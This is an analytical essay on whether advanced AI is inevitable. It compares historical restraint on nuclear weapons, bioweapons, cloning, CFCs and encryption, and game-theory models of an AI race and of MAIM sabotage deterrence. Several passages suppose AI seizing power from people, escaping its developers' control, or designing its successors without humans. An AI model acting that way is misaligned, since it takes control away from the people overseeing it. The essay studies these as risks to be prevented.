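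Dafoe's main example is Japan. In his account, its rulers gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. This lasted roughly 200 years. In 1853 an American naval officer, Matthew Perry, arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and within about 15 years Japan had set out to modernise. Dafoe chose this case because it is unusually clear-cut, so it shows that the mechanism he describes can operate, but not how often it does. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that Japan could hold out for so long only because it was an island.

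Milner and Solstad also argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion. They study how technology spreads between countries, most of which rely on inventions from abroad. Their argument could therefore explain why other countries would copy the first one to build advanced AI, but not why some country must build it first.

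A country loses this kind of competition if it holds back while its rivals go ahead. Japan gave up guns on its own, and a power that still had them ended Japan's isolation. If all the countries able to build frontier AI agreed to hold back, there would be no such outsider, at least at first. Dafoe doesn't conclude that AI is beyond control. He said in the same interview that if humanity could coordinate globally, it could deploy AI only as far as was safe, even if the problem of making AI do what people intend were only partly solved. He also thinks that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era, which would weaken the pressure to go ahead.

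People have become better at acting together over time, from villages to states and then to treaties between states, but determinists also tend to assume that humanity will remain as badly coordinated as it is now. A civilisation that could make and keep collective decisions could choose among the technologies available to it. AI might help by finding compromises that human negotiators miss. Dafoe describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which an AI system wrote better statements of common ground on political questions than the people employed for the same task. But agreeing on a statement is far easier than limiting a weapon, and cooperation would have to improve before AI became too capable or too widespread to control.

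### "Eventually" does not mean by 2050

Nick Bostrom defended a more careful version of the claim in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). His "technological completion conjecture" holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He argues that as science advances, even a neglected route to a capability becomes easier, until a tiny effort is enough.

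The conjecture could be false. Some physically possible technologies might be too hard to develop however long people tried, and people might never develop others that they could. Bostrom also accepts that development as a whole might stop. Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't include a date by which any technology will be developed. Bostrom thinks people can influence which capabilities come first, whereas Barnett and colleagues think even the order is largely fixed.

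People do not have to use a capability just because they have it, either. Eisikovits gives the example of smartphones, which seemed an unavoidable part of childhood until evidence emerged that they harmed teenagers' mental health. School districts across the United States then began to ban phones. The bans restricted use but did not stop companies from developing smartphones, so the example supports shaping AI rather than stopping it.

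Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns produces a date, but like Cotra's forecasts it ignores deliberate restraint, so it cannot show that a halt would fail. According to Obsolete, followers of effective accelerationism, a recent Silicon Valley movement, derive the inevitability of AGI from the second law of thermodynamics and say that the engine of progress, which they call "technocapital", cannot be stopped. Under that law, the entropy, or disorder, of an isolated system does not decrease, which is equally compatible with building AGI and with never building it.

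Under the strict ban, the ten laboratories together have about a 1% chance of a breakthrough each year, which adds up to about 21% by 2050, 63% over a century and 95% over three centuries. The breakthrough is therefore unlikely by 2050 even though it is nearly certain in the long run. A looser ban that left each laboratory a 1% chance every year would raise the chance by 2050 to 91%. A real ban would also have to become stricter over time to stay as effective, because cheaper computing would let more people attempt the work.

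Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay a technology. They dismiss the absence of human clones as evidence against inevitability because it has lasted only about one human generation. But if people held back advanced AI for another generation, until roughly 2050, the prediction that it will transform society by mid-century would probably fail, even if advanced AI were inevitable.

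Drago believes that a few decisions have already brought artificial general intelligence decades closer. Google published the research behind today's language models when it could have kept it private. OpenAI began as a non-profit, funded by donors who did not expect a return, and released ChatGPT although most of its staff doubted it would succeed. His figure of decades is a guess, and different people often invent the same thing at about the same time, which suggests that somebody else would have done much the same before long. Still, even a ten-year difference would matter a great deal to a forecast for 2050.

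### Whom the claim serves

Critics also question companies' motives for calling AI inevitable. Eisikovits points out that the people who build AI make their living from its adoption. The AI Now Institute, which criticises the industry's power, says that talk of AGI lends the subject "a veneer of inevitability", because if one company doesn't build it, another will. This helps attract investment and gives governments an excuse not to deal with the harm existing systems do. Scholars have long criticised determinism as undemocratic, according to Dotson (2015), and some have studied how people come to believe that a technology is unavoidable.

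These criticisms of motives and effects are good reasons to check the argument carefully, but a company can profit from a true claim. The critics also have interests. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing the kind of personal AI he recommends as an alternative, and Lovely has a forthcoming book on how to stop the AI industry, according to the Hoover Institution.

The objection about recruitment concerns both motives and the argument itself. Barnett and colleagues end their essay by inviting software engineers to work for them. Drago says people who really believed their cause was inevitable would not need to do anything for it. He compares them to Marx, who called revolution a law of history and still wrote a pamphlet to bring it about. But people can consistently think something will happen anyway and want it to happen sooner, as Barnett and colleagues say they do.

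But if new engineers can speed up automation, as their invitation implies, then engineers who refuse the work can slow it down. Drago thinks that few people can push the frontier of AI forward, and cites reports that Meta raised its offer to one researcher from $1 billion to $1.5 billion. One refusal would probably make little difference, because a rival could do the same work a little later. But if a large share of those researchers refused, they could delay AI until companies trained replacements or built AI that could do the research itself.

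## Have societies ever held back a technology they could have built?

Barnett and colleagues expect a society to hold back a technology only if it has a good substitute or its advantage comes slowly. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, sees much more restraint in history. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she wrote that the world "barely pursues any technologies" and listed valuable ones that she thought safety or ethical concerns had drastically slowed.

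Most unbuilt technologies aren't evidence of restraint, because nobody wants them. A useful test needs cases like those sought by AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, in which people could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it might harm others. Some of the best-known cases of restraint only partly meet that standard, and some attempts at restraint failed.

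### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963 the world had four nuclear powers. In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1963) said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), there are nine in 2026: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

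Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and predicting what would happen without one. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on a partial ban that summer. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the recognised nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. So his forecast may have failed partly because governments acted on it.

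Later forecasts were also too high. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the CIA predicted that ten more countries had the means and the motive to build nuclear weapons, according to the American history site Bunk. Only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa built them, and South Africa later dismantled its six warheads.

Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen launched one, and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. About two-thirds of the countries that considered the bomb never got it, but more than half of those that launched a programme did. The most determined governments were probably the ones that launched programmes. It may also be easier to give up a weapon before laboratories and careers depend on it.

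The treaty has done much less to restrain the countries that already had the bomb. SIPRI estimates that they held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, and it expects the total to start rising again. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February. In May, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row.

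### Biological weapons

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969. Three years later, governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. A British draft would also have banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text.

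At the end of 1971, shortly before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest and most sophisticated that any nation had undertaken, and says it continued at least into the 1990s. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not prove otherwise for years. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989.

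From 1949 the Soviet Union also ran a campaign falsely claiming that the United States was using biological weapons around the world, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, so honest members had no easy way to expose cheating or to clear themselves. Russia denies having biological weapons, but NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* reports that Western officials still question its compliance, partly because ordinary medical laboratories could support a weapons programme.

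### Genetic engineering and cloning

In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying new genes might spread disease. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The American government issued guidelines in 1976. By 1978, scientists had used the technique to make human insulin in bacteria, so the pause did not delay the field much.

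Restraint has lasted much longer for human cloning. Scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, and many countries then banned the cloning of people. Thirty years later there is no confirmed human clone. (A company linked to a religious sect announced a cloned baby in 2002 but never produced evidence.)

Germline editing changes an embryo's genes in a way its descendants can inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited twin girls as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Grace considers genetic modification of humans a notable case because it could make countries more competitive, yet they have barely pursued it, even without an explicit agreement to hold back. But any advantage would come slowly, because embryos edited today would take about 20 years to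 become adults.

### Nuclear power, CFCs and geoengineering

Many countries restricted nuclear power even though it was commercially available. Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its plants. Barnett and colleagues point out that coal and gas could replace it. Still, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that some countries accept net costs of billions or tens of billions of dollars a year, and thousands or tens of thousands of deaths, to avoid nuclear power.

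Restricting a technology's use can also slow its development. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, AI Impacts, 2023) notes that nuclear plants at first became cheaper as countries built more of them. In the United States, costs began to rise around 1970, and safety oversight eventually made plants about ten times as expensive to build. With fewer plants under construction, engineers also had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely.

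Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, were easier to replace. Chemists warned in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 researchers reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and gradually ended nearly all production. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again soon afterwards. Unlike the Soviet weapons programme, this breach left evidence in the air that other countries could measure for themselves.

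Geoengineering is harder to explain if restraint requires a substitute. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) estimates that spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could stop or reverse global warming for $1–10 billion a year. It estimates the worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, and the benefit to a single large country at tens of billions or more. By these estimates, a large country could profit by acting alone, but none has.

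Governments say they know too little about the risks of geoengineering, and opposition from climate scientists and campaigners has prevented much of the research into those risks. That opposition weakened quickly after Paul Crutzen, a respected scientist, changed his position and published a paper in 2006 on using particles to limit warming. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold. The taboo on this research had depended heavily on the views of prominent scientists. A government may still decide to try geoengineering, because the worst effects of warming have yet to come.

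### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, American law classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. The government investigated him for about three years, then closed the case without charging him. It also promoted the Clipper Chip, which would encrypt phone calls while officials held spare keys, but hardly anyone bought it. By 2000 the government had dropped most of its export restrictions.

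Barnett and colleagues also cite Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early 19th century, which smugglers evaded by taking designs abroad. But Britain was trying to keep an advantage it was already using, so other countries had good reason to break the ban and gained nothing by respecting it. A treaty that also binds the leading country gives the others more reason to comply, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived for decades with unequal rules.

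### Does restraint require a substitute or a slow advantage?

The middle three columns of this table are rough judgements:

| What people held back | Period | Substitute | Advantage | Would outsiders notice a breach? | Who broke or escaped the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 1968 to now | For some, an ally's protection | Very large, within years | A test, yes; early work, often not | Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty; North Korea left it |
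| Biological weapons | 1972 to now | Other weapons | Uncertain | Rarely | Soviet Union |
| Nuclear power | Italy from 1987, Germany from 2011 | Coal, gas, renewables | Moderate, over decades | Yes | Nobody |
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 to February 1975 | Safer experiments | Large, but years away | Rarely | No well-known breach |
| Human cloning and germline editing | 1990s to now | Fertility treatment, embryo screening | Small, over a generation | Only if somebody talks | He Jiankui |
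| Geoengineering | 1974 to now | Cutting emissions, slowly | Very large, but shared by all | Yes, on a large scale | Nobody on a large scale |
| CFCs | 1987 to now | Other chemicals | Small | Yes, in air samples | Producers in eastern China |
| Strong encryption | 1990s | Nothing as secure | Large, immediate | Rarely | Programmers and users in many countries |

Much of the table supports Barnett and colleagues. Restraint largely held for CFCs, which had good substitutes, and for cloning, which offered little immediate advantage. Encryption was immediately useful and had no comparable substitute, and the attempt to control it failed within a decade.

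The early history of the bomb is evidence that great powers are hard to hold back. Wellerstein's *Proliferation, Nuclear* lists first tests by the United States in 1945, then the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and, in 1964, China. All five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council had the bomb within 19 years of the first test. The later Non-Proliferation Treaty persuaded many other countries to do without it, but never made a great power give it up. This matters for AI because the countries most able to build it are also great powers.

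The strongest evidence against the claim also comes from nuclear weapons. Nothing else gives a small country comparable power to deter an invasion, yet 21 of the 31 countries on Bleek's list never acquired them, and South Africa gave them up. Barnett and colleagues could answer that many of these countries had a nuclear-armed ally's protection as a substitute. West Germany and Japan had that protection, but South Africa did not. And if an ally's promise counts as a substitute, governments can create substitutes by negotiation, so nobody can tell from the technology alone whether restraint will fail.

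Biological weapons fit the claim badly for a different reason. The Soviet Union already had a vast nuclear arsenal, and the military value of germs was doubtful, since they act slowly and can spread to the army that uses them. Complying should have been easy under the substitute rule, but the Soviet Union cheated anyway, probably in part because it expected not to be caught. A substitute makes restraint easier, but it doesn't remove the temptation to cheat in secret.

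Eight cases are too few to separate these influences. Encryption, for example, had no substitute and brought an immediate advantage, and it was also free to copy and almost impossible to police. Attempts to restrict it could have failed for any of these reasons. A better test would be a technology that offered a quick and exclusive advantage but needed large, visible factories. Nuclear weapons come closest, and efforts to hold them back had mixed results.

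Who receives a technology's benefits may matter as much as their size. Korzekwa considers this the main reason to doubt that AI Impacts' cases show strong resistance to temptation. For example, nuclear power gives everyone nearby cleaner air, but the company that runs the plant cannot charge them for it.

The people who decide whether to allow a technology may also have little to gain from it. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. Korzekwa thinks such trials might have brought forward covid vaccines by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, yet the first one took place only after several vaccines had been approved by the usual route. Regulators get the blame if they allow something that goes wrong, but little credit if it goes well and little blame for the benefits lost when they refuse something. That gives them a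 strong reason to be cautious, whatever the benefit to society.

### Technologies that left few records

The cases above are famous, so they may not be typical. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has looked for less familiar ones. He wrote in a comment on an online forum that his list had reached about 160 candidates, but warned that many needed much more investigation. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), his essay, describes some of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological weapons that would have scattered "death dust". The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. England went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

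Maas argues that we underestimate how often people have held back technologies they could have built. The weapons that governments built are well known, but a cancelled project may survive only in a footnote or a secret file. Suppose governments seriously considered 100 powerful technologies, built 70 and abandoned 30. If records survived for all 70 but for only ten of the abandoned ones, a historian would find ten cases of restraint among 80 technologies, or 12.5%, when the true rate was 30%.

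Other errors would make restraint look more common than it is. A failed ban can look successful if violations are kept secret, as the Biological Weapons Convention did to many people for years. People who search for examples of restraint may also include technologies that didn't work well enough. Maas says American drivers in the early 20th century turned away from electric cars because petrol cars seemed more masculine and better suited to touring, but the poor batteries of the time are at least as plausible an explanation. He also lists nuclear-powered aircraft, which governments abandoned over cost as well as risk.

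Maas accepts that motives are often hard to establish. A government that cancels a project because it's dangerous may call it impractical, and historians may believe the government. He finds only a few cases in which moral concerns, treaties or public pressure seem to have been decisive. He still thinks states have restrained themselves more often than their interests would predict, and more often than people at the time expected. The forecasts by Kennedy and the CIA support the claim about expectations.

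Grace adds that people often fail to pursue even technologies that nobody opposes. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930, but nobody made a serious effort to turn the mould into a drug until 1939. She concludes that economic pressure to develop technology is weaker than people assume. This is a good reply to the claim that technologies are invented soon after they become possible, but it is less relevant to AI, which companies are already working hard to develop.

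### How AI compares

AI currently resembles some of the technologies that people managed to restrict, because training a frontier model takes enormous data centres full of specialised chips, which only a few companies can afford. In this respect it is more like enriching uranium than writing an encryption program. Korzekwa expects the lessons of nuclear power to apply better if powerful AI needs large facilities and easily tracked equipment than if anyone can build it with ordinary hardware.

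The resemblance weakens once a model exists. If its trained parameters leak, or the developer publishes them, people can copy them as easily as they copied PGP. A rule might therefore stop a company from training a new model but not remove one already on thousands of computers. As with biological weapons, inspection is also difficult, because a data centre that trains a dangerous model may look much like one that updates a search engine.

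AI also lacks several features that made past technologies easier to hold back. Maas finds that countries gave up a technology more easily when it required a long and uncertain effort with nothing profitable to sell along the way, but AI companies can sell each improvement as they make it. Restraint was easier when a single institution controlled the work and could cancel it. In the early 1990s the American military research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think", but no agency could cancel today's work, which is spread across competing companies and countries. Maas also found less public aversion to AI than to the technologies that were successfully held back, though he was writing in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared.

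Scientists alone probably have less power to stop AI than biologists had over recombinant DNA. The biologists paused early, when the field was small and hardly anyone was making money from it. Korzekwa doubts that a taboo like the one on geoengineering would work for AI, because so many people have already built careers on AI. He has more hope for norms that support enforceable rules. An executive who built an unlicensed nuclear reactor would lose his reputation as well as his licence, and Korzekwa thinks the world would be much safer if people disapproved as strongly of building AI in violation of regulations.

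Grace argues that dangerous AI might belong with the useless inventions. If a system would probably kill the people who built it, they would have no more reason to build it than a machine that injured its owner. Countries could then refrain out of self-interest, without a treaty. But developers would have to recognise the danger in time and agree about it. Those who thought the risk was small, or expected to profit before any harm occurred, would still be tempted to build it.

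Whether a restriction is enough also depends on how many violations the world could survive. Most past technologies did more harm as their use spread, so a partly effective rule still prevented a good deal of damage. Korzekwa points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, controls that worked only as well as those on nuclear weapons, which nine countries now have, would not be enough.

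Grace also criticises people who treat a temporary delay as worthless. Holding AI back until 2050 would mean delaying it for about 24 years. The limits on nuclear weapons, CFCs and human cloning have all lasted longer, though none had to hold back an industry in which the richest companies and the great powers were already competing.

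## Are developers and states locked into a race?

A company or government may think AI is advancing too fast and still speed up, because it expects a rival to go ahead regardless. This is a race in the strict sense, a competition in which each side hurries mainly because it fears the other will get there first. Many people who think nobody can stop AI see the race as a trap in which everyone might prefer to go slower but nobody can risk slowing down alone. Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, can show when they are right.

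### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and spend longer in prison than if both had kept quiet. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each would rather hunt the stag if the other will too, but goes after a hare if he doubts his partner. So the hunters, unlike the suspects, can cooperate out of self-interest if they trust each other.

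Whether states are locked into an AI race may depend on how dangerous the race is. Suppose that two states can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 0. If either races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe in which both score −100. Otherwise, the winner scores 10 and the loser −10. A state that races alone wins, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. Racing alone therefore scores 10(1 − p) − 100p on average, which is better than 0 only if p is below 1/11, or about 9%.

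The numbers are invented, but they show how the best choice changes with the risk:

| Average score for one state | Risk 5% | Risk 10% | Risk 10% for a lone race, 25% for a joint one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 4.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Its rival races alone | −14.5 | −19 | −19 |
| Both race | −5 | −10 | −25 |

At a risk of 5%, a state does better by racing whether or not its rival does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both states race and score −5, although both would score 0 if neither raced.

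At 10%, the game becomes a stag hunt. If the rival holds back, racing alone scores −1, so a state does better by holding back too. If the rival races, the danger exists anyway, and a state does better by racing too than by losing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither state can gain by changing its choice alone.

In the last column, competition makes both states careless, so a joint race is more dangerous than a lone one. A state that holds back while its rival races scores −19. Once the risk from a joint race rises above 19%, joining in scores lower still, and restraint is the best choice whatever the rival does.

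States in a stag hunt can still end up racing. If the risk is 10% whether one state races or both do, a state should hold back only if it is more than 90% sure that its rival will too. If the risk is 20%, it needs to be only 40% sure. The two states may also disagree about the danger. A state that puts the risk at 5% will race whatever its rival does. A rival that puts it at 20% then does better to race as well, although it would much prefer that neither did.

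### What the published models add

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams each choose a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The teams also have a level of "enmity", which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

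When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the formula for the risk of disaster is simple:

risk = 1 − μ ÷ (e × n)

Here n is the number of teams, e is their enmity and μ is the highest capability a team can have. (If the formula gives a negative number, the risk is zero.) A large μ means that skill matters more than carelessness in deciding who wins. The formulas are longer when teams know more. With μ at 2 and enmity at its maximum of 1, they give these risks:

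| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous because each team has less reason to be careful. A team that cuts corners on safety adds danger in the cases where it would have won anyway. Those are half of all cases with two evenly matched teams, but only a fifth with five.

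Knowing rivals' capabilities can also make a race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival just behind has to take them to stay in front. Negotiating mutual inspections of laboratories could therefore increase the risk, because rivals may discover how close the race is. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder to build trust, and lower enmity reduces the risk in every version of their model. With five fully informed teams, halving enmity cuts the risk from 67% to 45%.

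In that model, a disaster is never worse for a team than the success of a rival it hates. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, dropped this restriction and asked when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. They consider two states that can each race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth between 0 and 1, depending on how much the winner shares. Losing control of the AI harms both states by an amount C, which can be much larger than 1. The winner has a 15% chance of losing control if it raced and none if it paused, but pausing makes a state less likely to win.

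For two equally capable states, their formulas show how large C must be before pausing pays. "Uncertainty" here means how unsure the states are about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and what it would take:

| Assumptions | Pausing pays if the rival pauses | Pausing pays even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| The same, with twice the uncertainty | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
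| The same as the first row, but a safe loss is worth 0.3 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| The same as the first row, but racing carries a 5% risk | C above 2.9 | C above 5.2 |

Between the two thresholds, the states are in a stag hunt, which Roussel and colleagues call "Trust". If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to try to overtake it. In the last row, a lower risk makes pausing less attractive if the rival pauses, but more attractive if the rival races. In the model, a state gains speed only by giving up safety, so a less reckless rival gains less of a lead.

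These thresholds look low, since human extinction would presumably be far more than nine times as bad for a state as winning would be good. But a pause is unusually attractive in the model because it removes all the risk and one of the states still builds superintelligence in the end, so the states lose only speed. A real moratorium might leave some of the danger or postpone the benefits for decades. Roussel and colleagues also treat the race as a single decision by two unified governments, and they expect more competitors to make a pause harder to sustain.

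The paper argues that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see losing control of AI as a serious danger. Its evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. This evidence shows that the worry has spread, but the paper's model depends on what national policymakers believe. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper had not been peer-reviewed.

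### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, identify four assumptions behind the view that a country, usually the United States, should race:

- Somebody can build AGI soon.
- Whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as enough of a lead to achieve "complete world domination".
- A country's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
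- A rival is already racing or probably will.

The argument is strongest for people who fear the rival's values. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. Also in 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China proposed developing AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. The Trump administration titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*.

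In the two-state game, this fear makes restraint much harder. If losing the race is scored at −100, as bad as a catastrophe, instead of −10, a state whose rival is racing does better to race too, unless catastrophe is certain. In a passage quoted by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence Strategy* compares this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". It warns that officials who thought this way might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI.

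Supporters of racing also argue that speed could make AI safer. Researchers can learn more about controlling powerful models once such models exist, and the models may do some of the research themselves. Aschenbrenner adds that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on safety, whereas one with a rival close behind could not. And if AGI would cure diseases and make people richer, people would go without those benefits for every year it was delayed.

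### Arguments against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept most of these assumptions for the sake of argument but reply that even the winner would probably regret the race. They describe five ways it could lead to catastrophe. AI could seize power from people, or whoever controlled it could use it to dominate everyone else. A country about to lose could start a war, rapid change could make institutions collapse, and competition could push people to gradually hand over control to AI. Making AI do what its developers intend would remove only the danger that it seizes power. Governments would have to deal with much of the rest through laws and treaties, which take time.

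They also doubt that racing helps safety research. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Much safety research also measures whether models are dangerous, which is of little use if competition prevents anyone from acting on the results. This is a good argument if researchers mainly lack time, but a weaker one if, as supporters of racing believe, they mainly lack models capable enough to learn from or to help them.

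The winner might not gain a decisive advantage either. A country with slightly better AI than its rival may be only slightly stronger, so it might need a lead of many model generations to dominate. It would have trouble keeping such a lead, because a rival could steal the model or train its own on the model's answers. It would also have to turn its lead into weapons faster than the rival could respond. An intelligence explosion might create a large enough lead, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its AI.

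They illustrate the argument with a series of payoff tables, which begin as a prisoner's dilemma and end as a stag hunt. The numbers only rank the outcomes:

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
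| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The catastrophic risks have surprisingly little effect here, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both sides race but not when one races alone. The second row is therefore still a prisoner's dilemma. They could have made the case more directly, since AI that escapes a lone racer's control harms that country too. In the two-state game, a risk of about 9% that this happens is enough by itself to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

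In their final table, racing is still the best response to a rival that races. But they argue that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes rivals more likely to race too, whereas a country that holds back can offer them an agreement. They don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) groups the dangers to a country in an AI race into three: its rival could win, the race could cause a war, or people could lose control of AI. It covers war in the most detail. Both sides might automate military decisions to save time. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so each side might overestimate its own strength and enter a crisis expecting to win. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and China and the United States already risk fighting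 over the island.

There are also reasons to expect peace. Politicians may not take superintelligence seriously enough to fight over it, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over data centres that look harmless. But Rendall and colleagues think a government that saw its rival's AI begin to improve itself very quickly might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

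They object that Aschenbrenner's plan requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, and then to make China accept its rules. It also requires an American government that would use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. Even if all this worked, they argue, nothing would prevent an American leader from using superintelligence to become a dictator.

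One suggestion is that countries could start by giving away what they learn about controlling AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have harmed both countries. Giving away this knowledge doesn't require trust, but it might help a rival catch up, because some techniques that make a model easier to control would also make it more useful.

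Leonard Dung wrote or co-wrote *Against racing to AGI*, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and the moratorium model by Roussel and colleagues, so these papers are not fully independent and their similar conclusions are unsurprising.

### Could threats of sabotage prevent a race?

A country that can't trust its rival to hold back might threaten to stop it by force. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They expect powerful states to sabotage any project that seems about to give a rival superintelligence, first in secret, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. If every country expects its project to be sabotaged, none has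 much reason to try to build superintelligence.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, countries would instead act before a rival's project succeeded.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, object that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone. A country would lose its project whether it gave it up or had it sabotaged, so it might as well try. In the two-state game, a lone racer expects to gain 4.5 at a risk of 5%. If sabotage only returns it to 0, racing is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of avoiding sabotage, which supports their objection. If sabotage instead leaves it with a loss of 5, for example from wasted investment, racing stops being worthwhile once the chance of sabotage exceeds about 47%.

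Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. Countries could reserve their most serious threats for the riskiest methods, above all letting AI design its successors without human involvement. A rival that wanted to continue would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions.

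David Abecassis, another critic, thinks that once AI begins to improve itself, superintelligence might arrive within days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put this at months or years. They also argue that many of the dangers critics blame on MAIM, such as an attack based on poor intelligence, would exist in any race to superintelligence. The second point is reasonable, but a government that has publicly threatened to attack may find it harder to back down.

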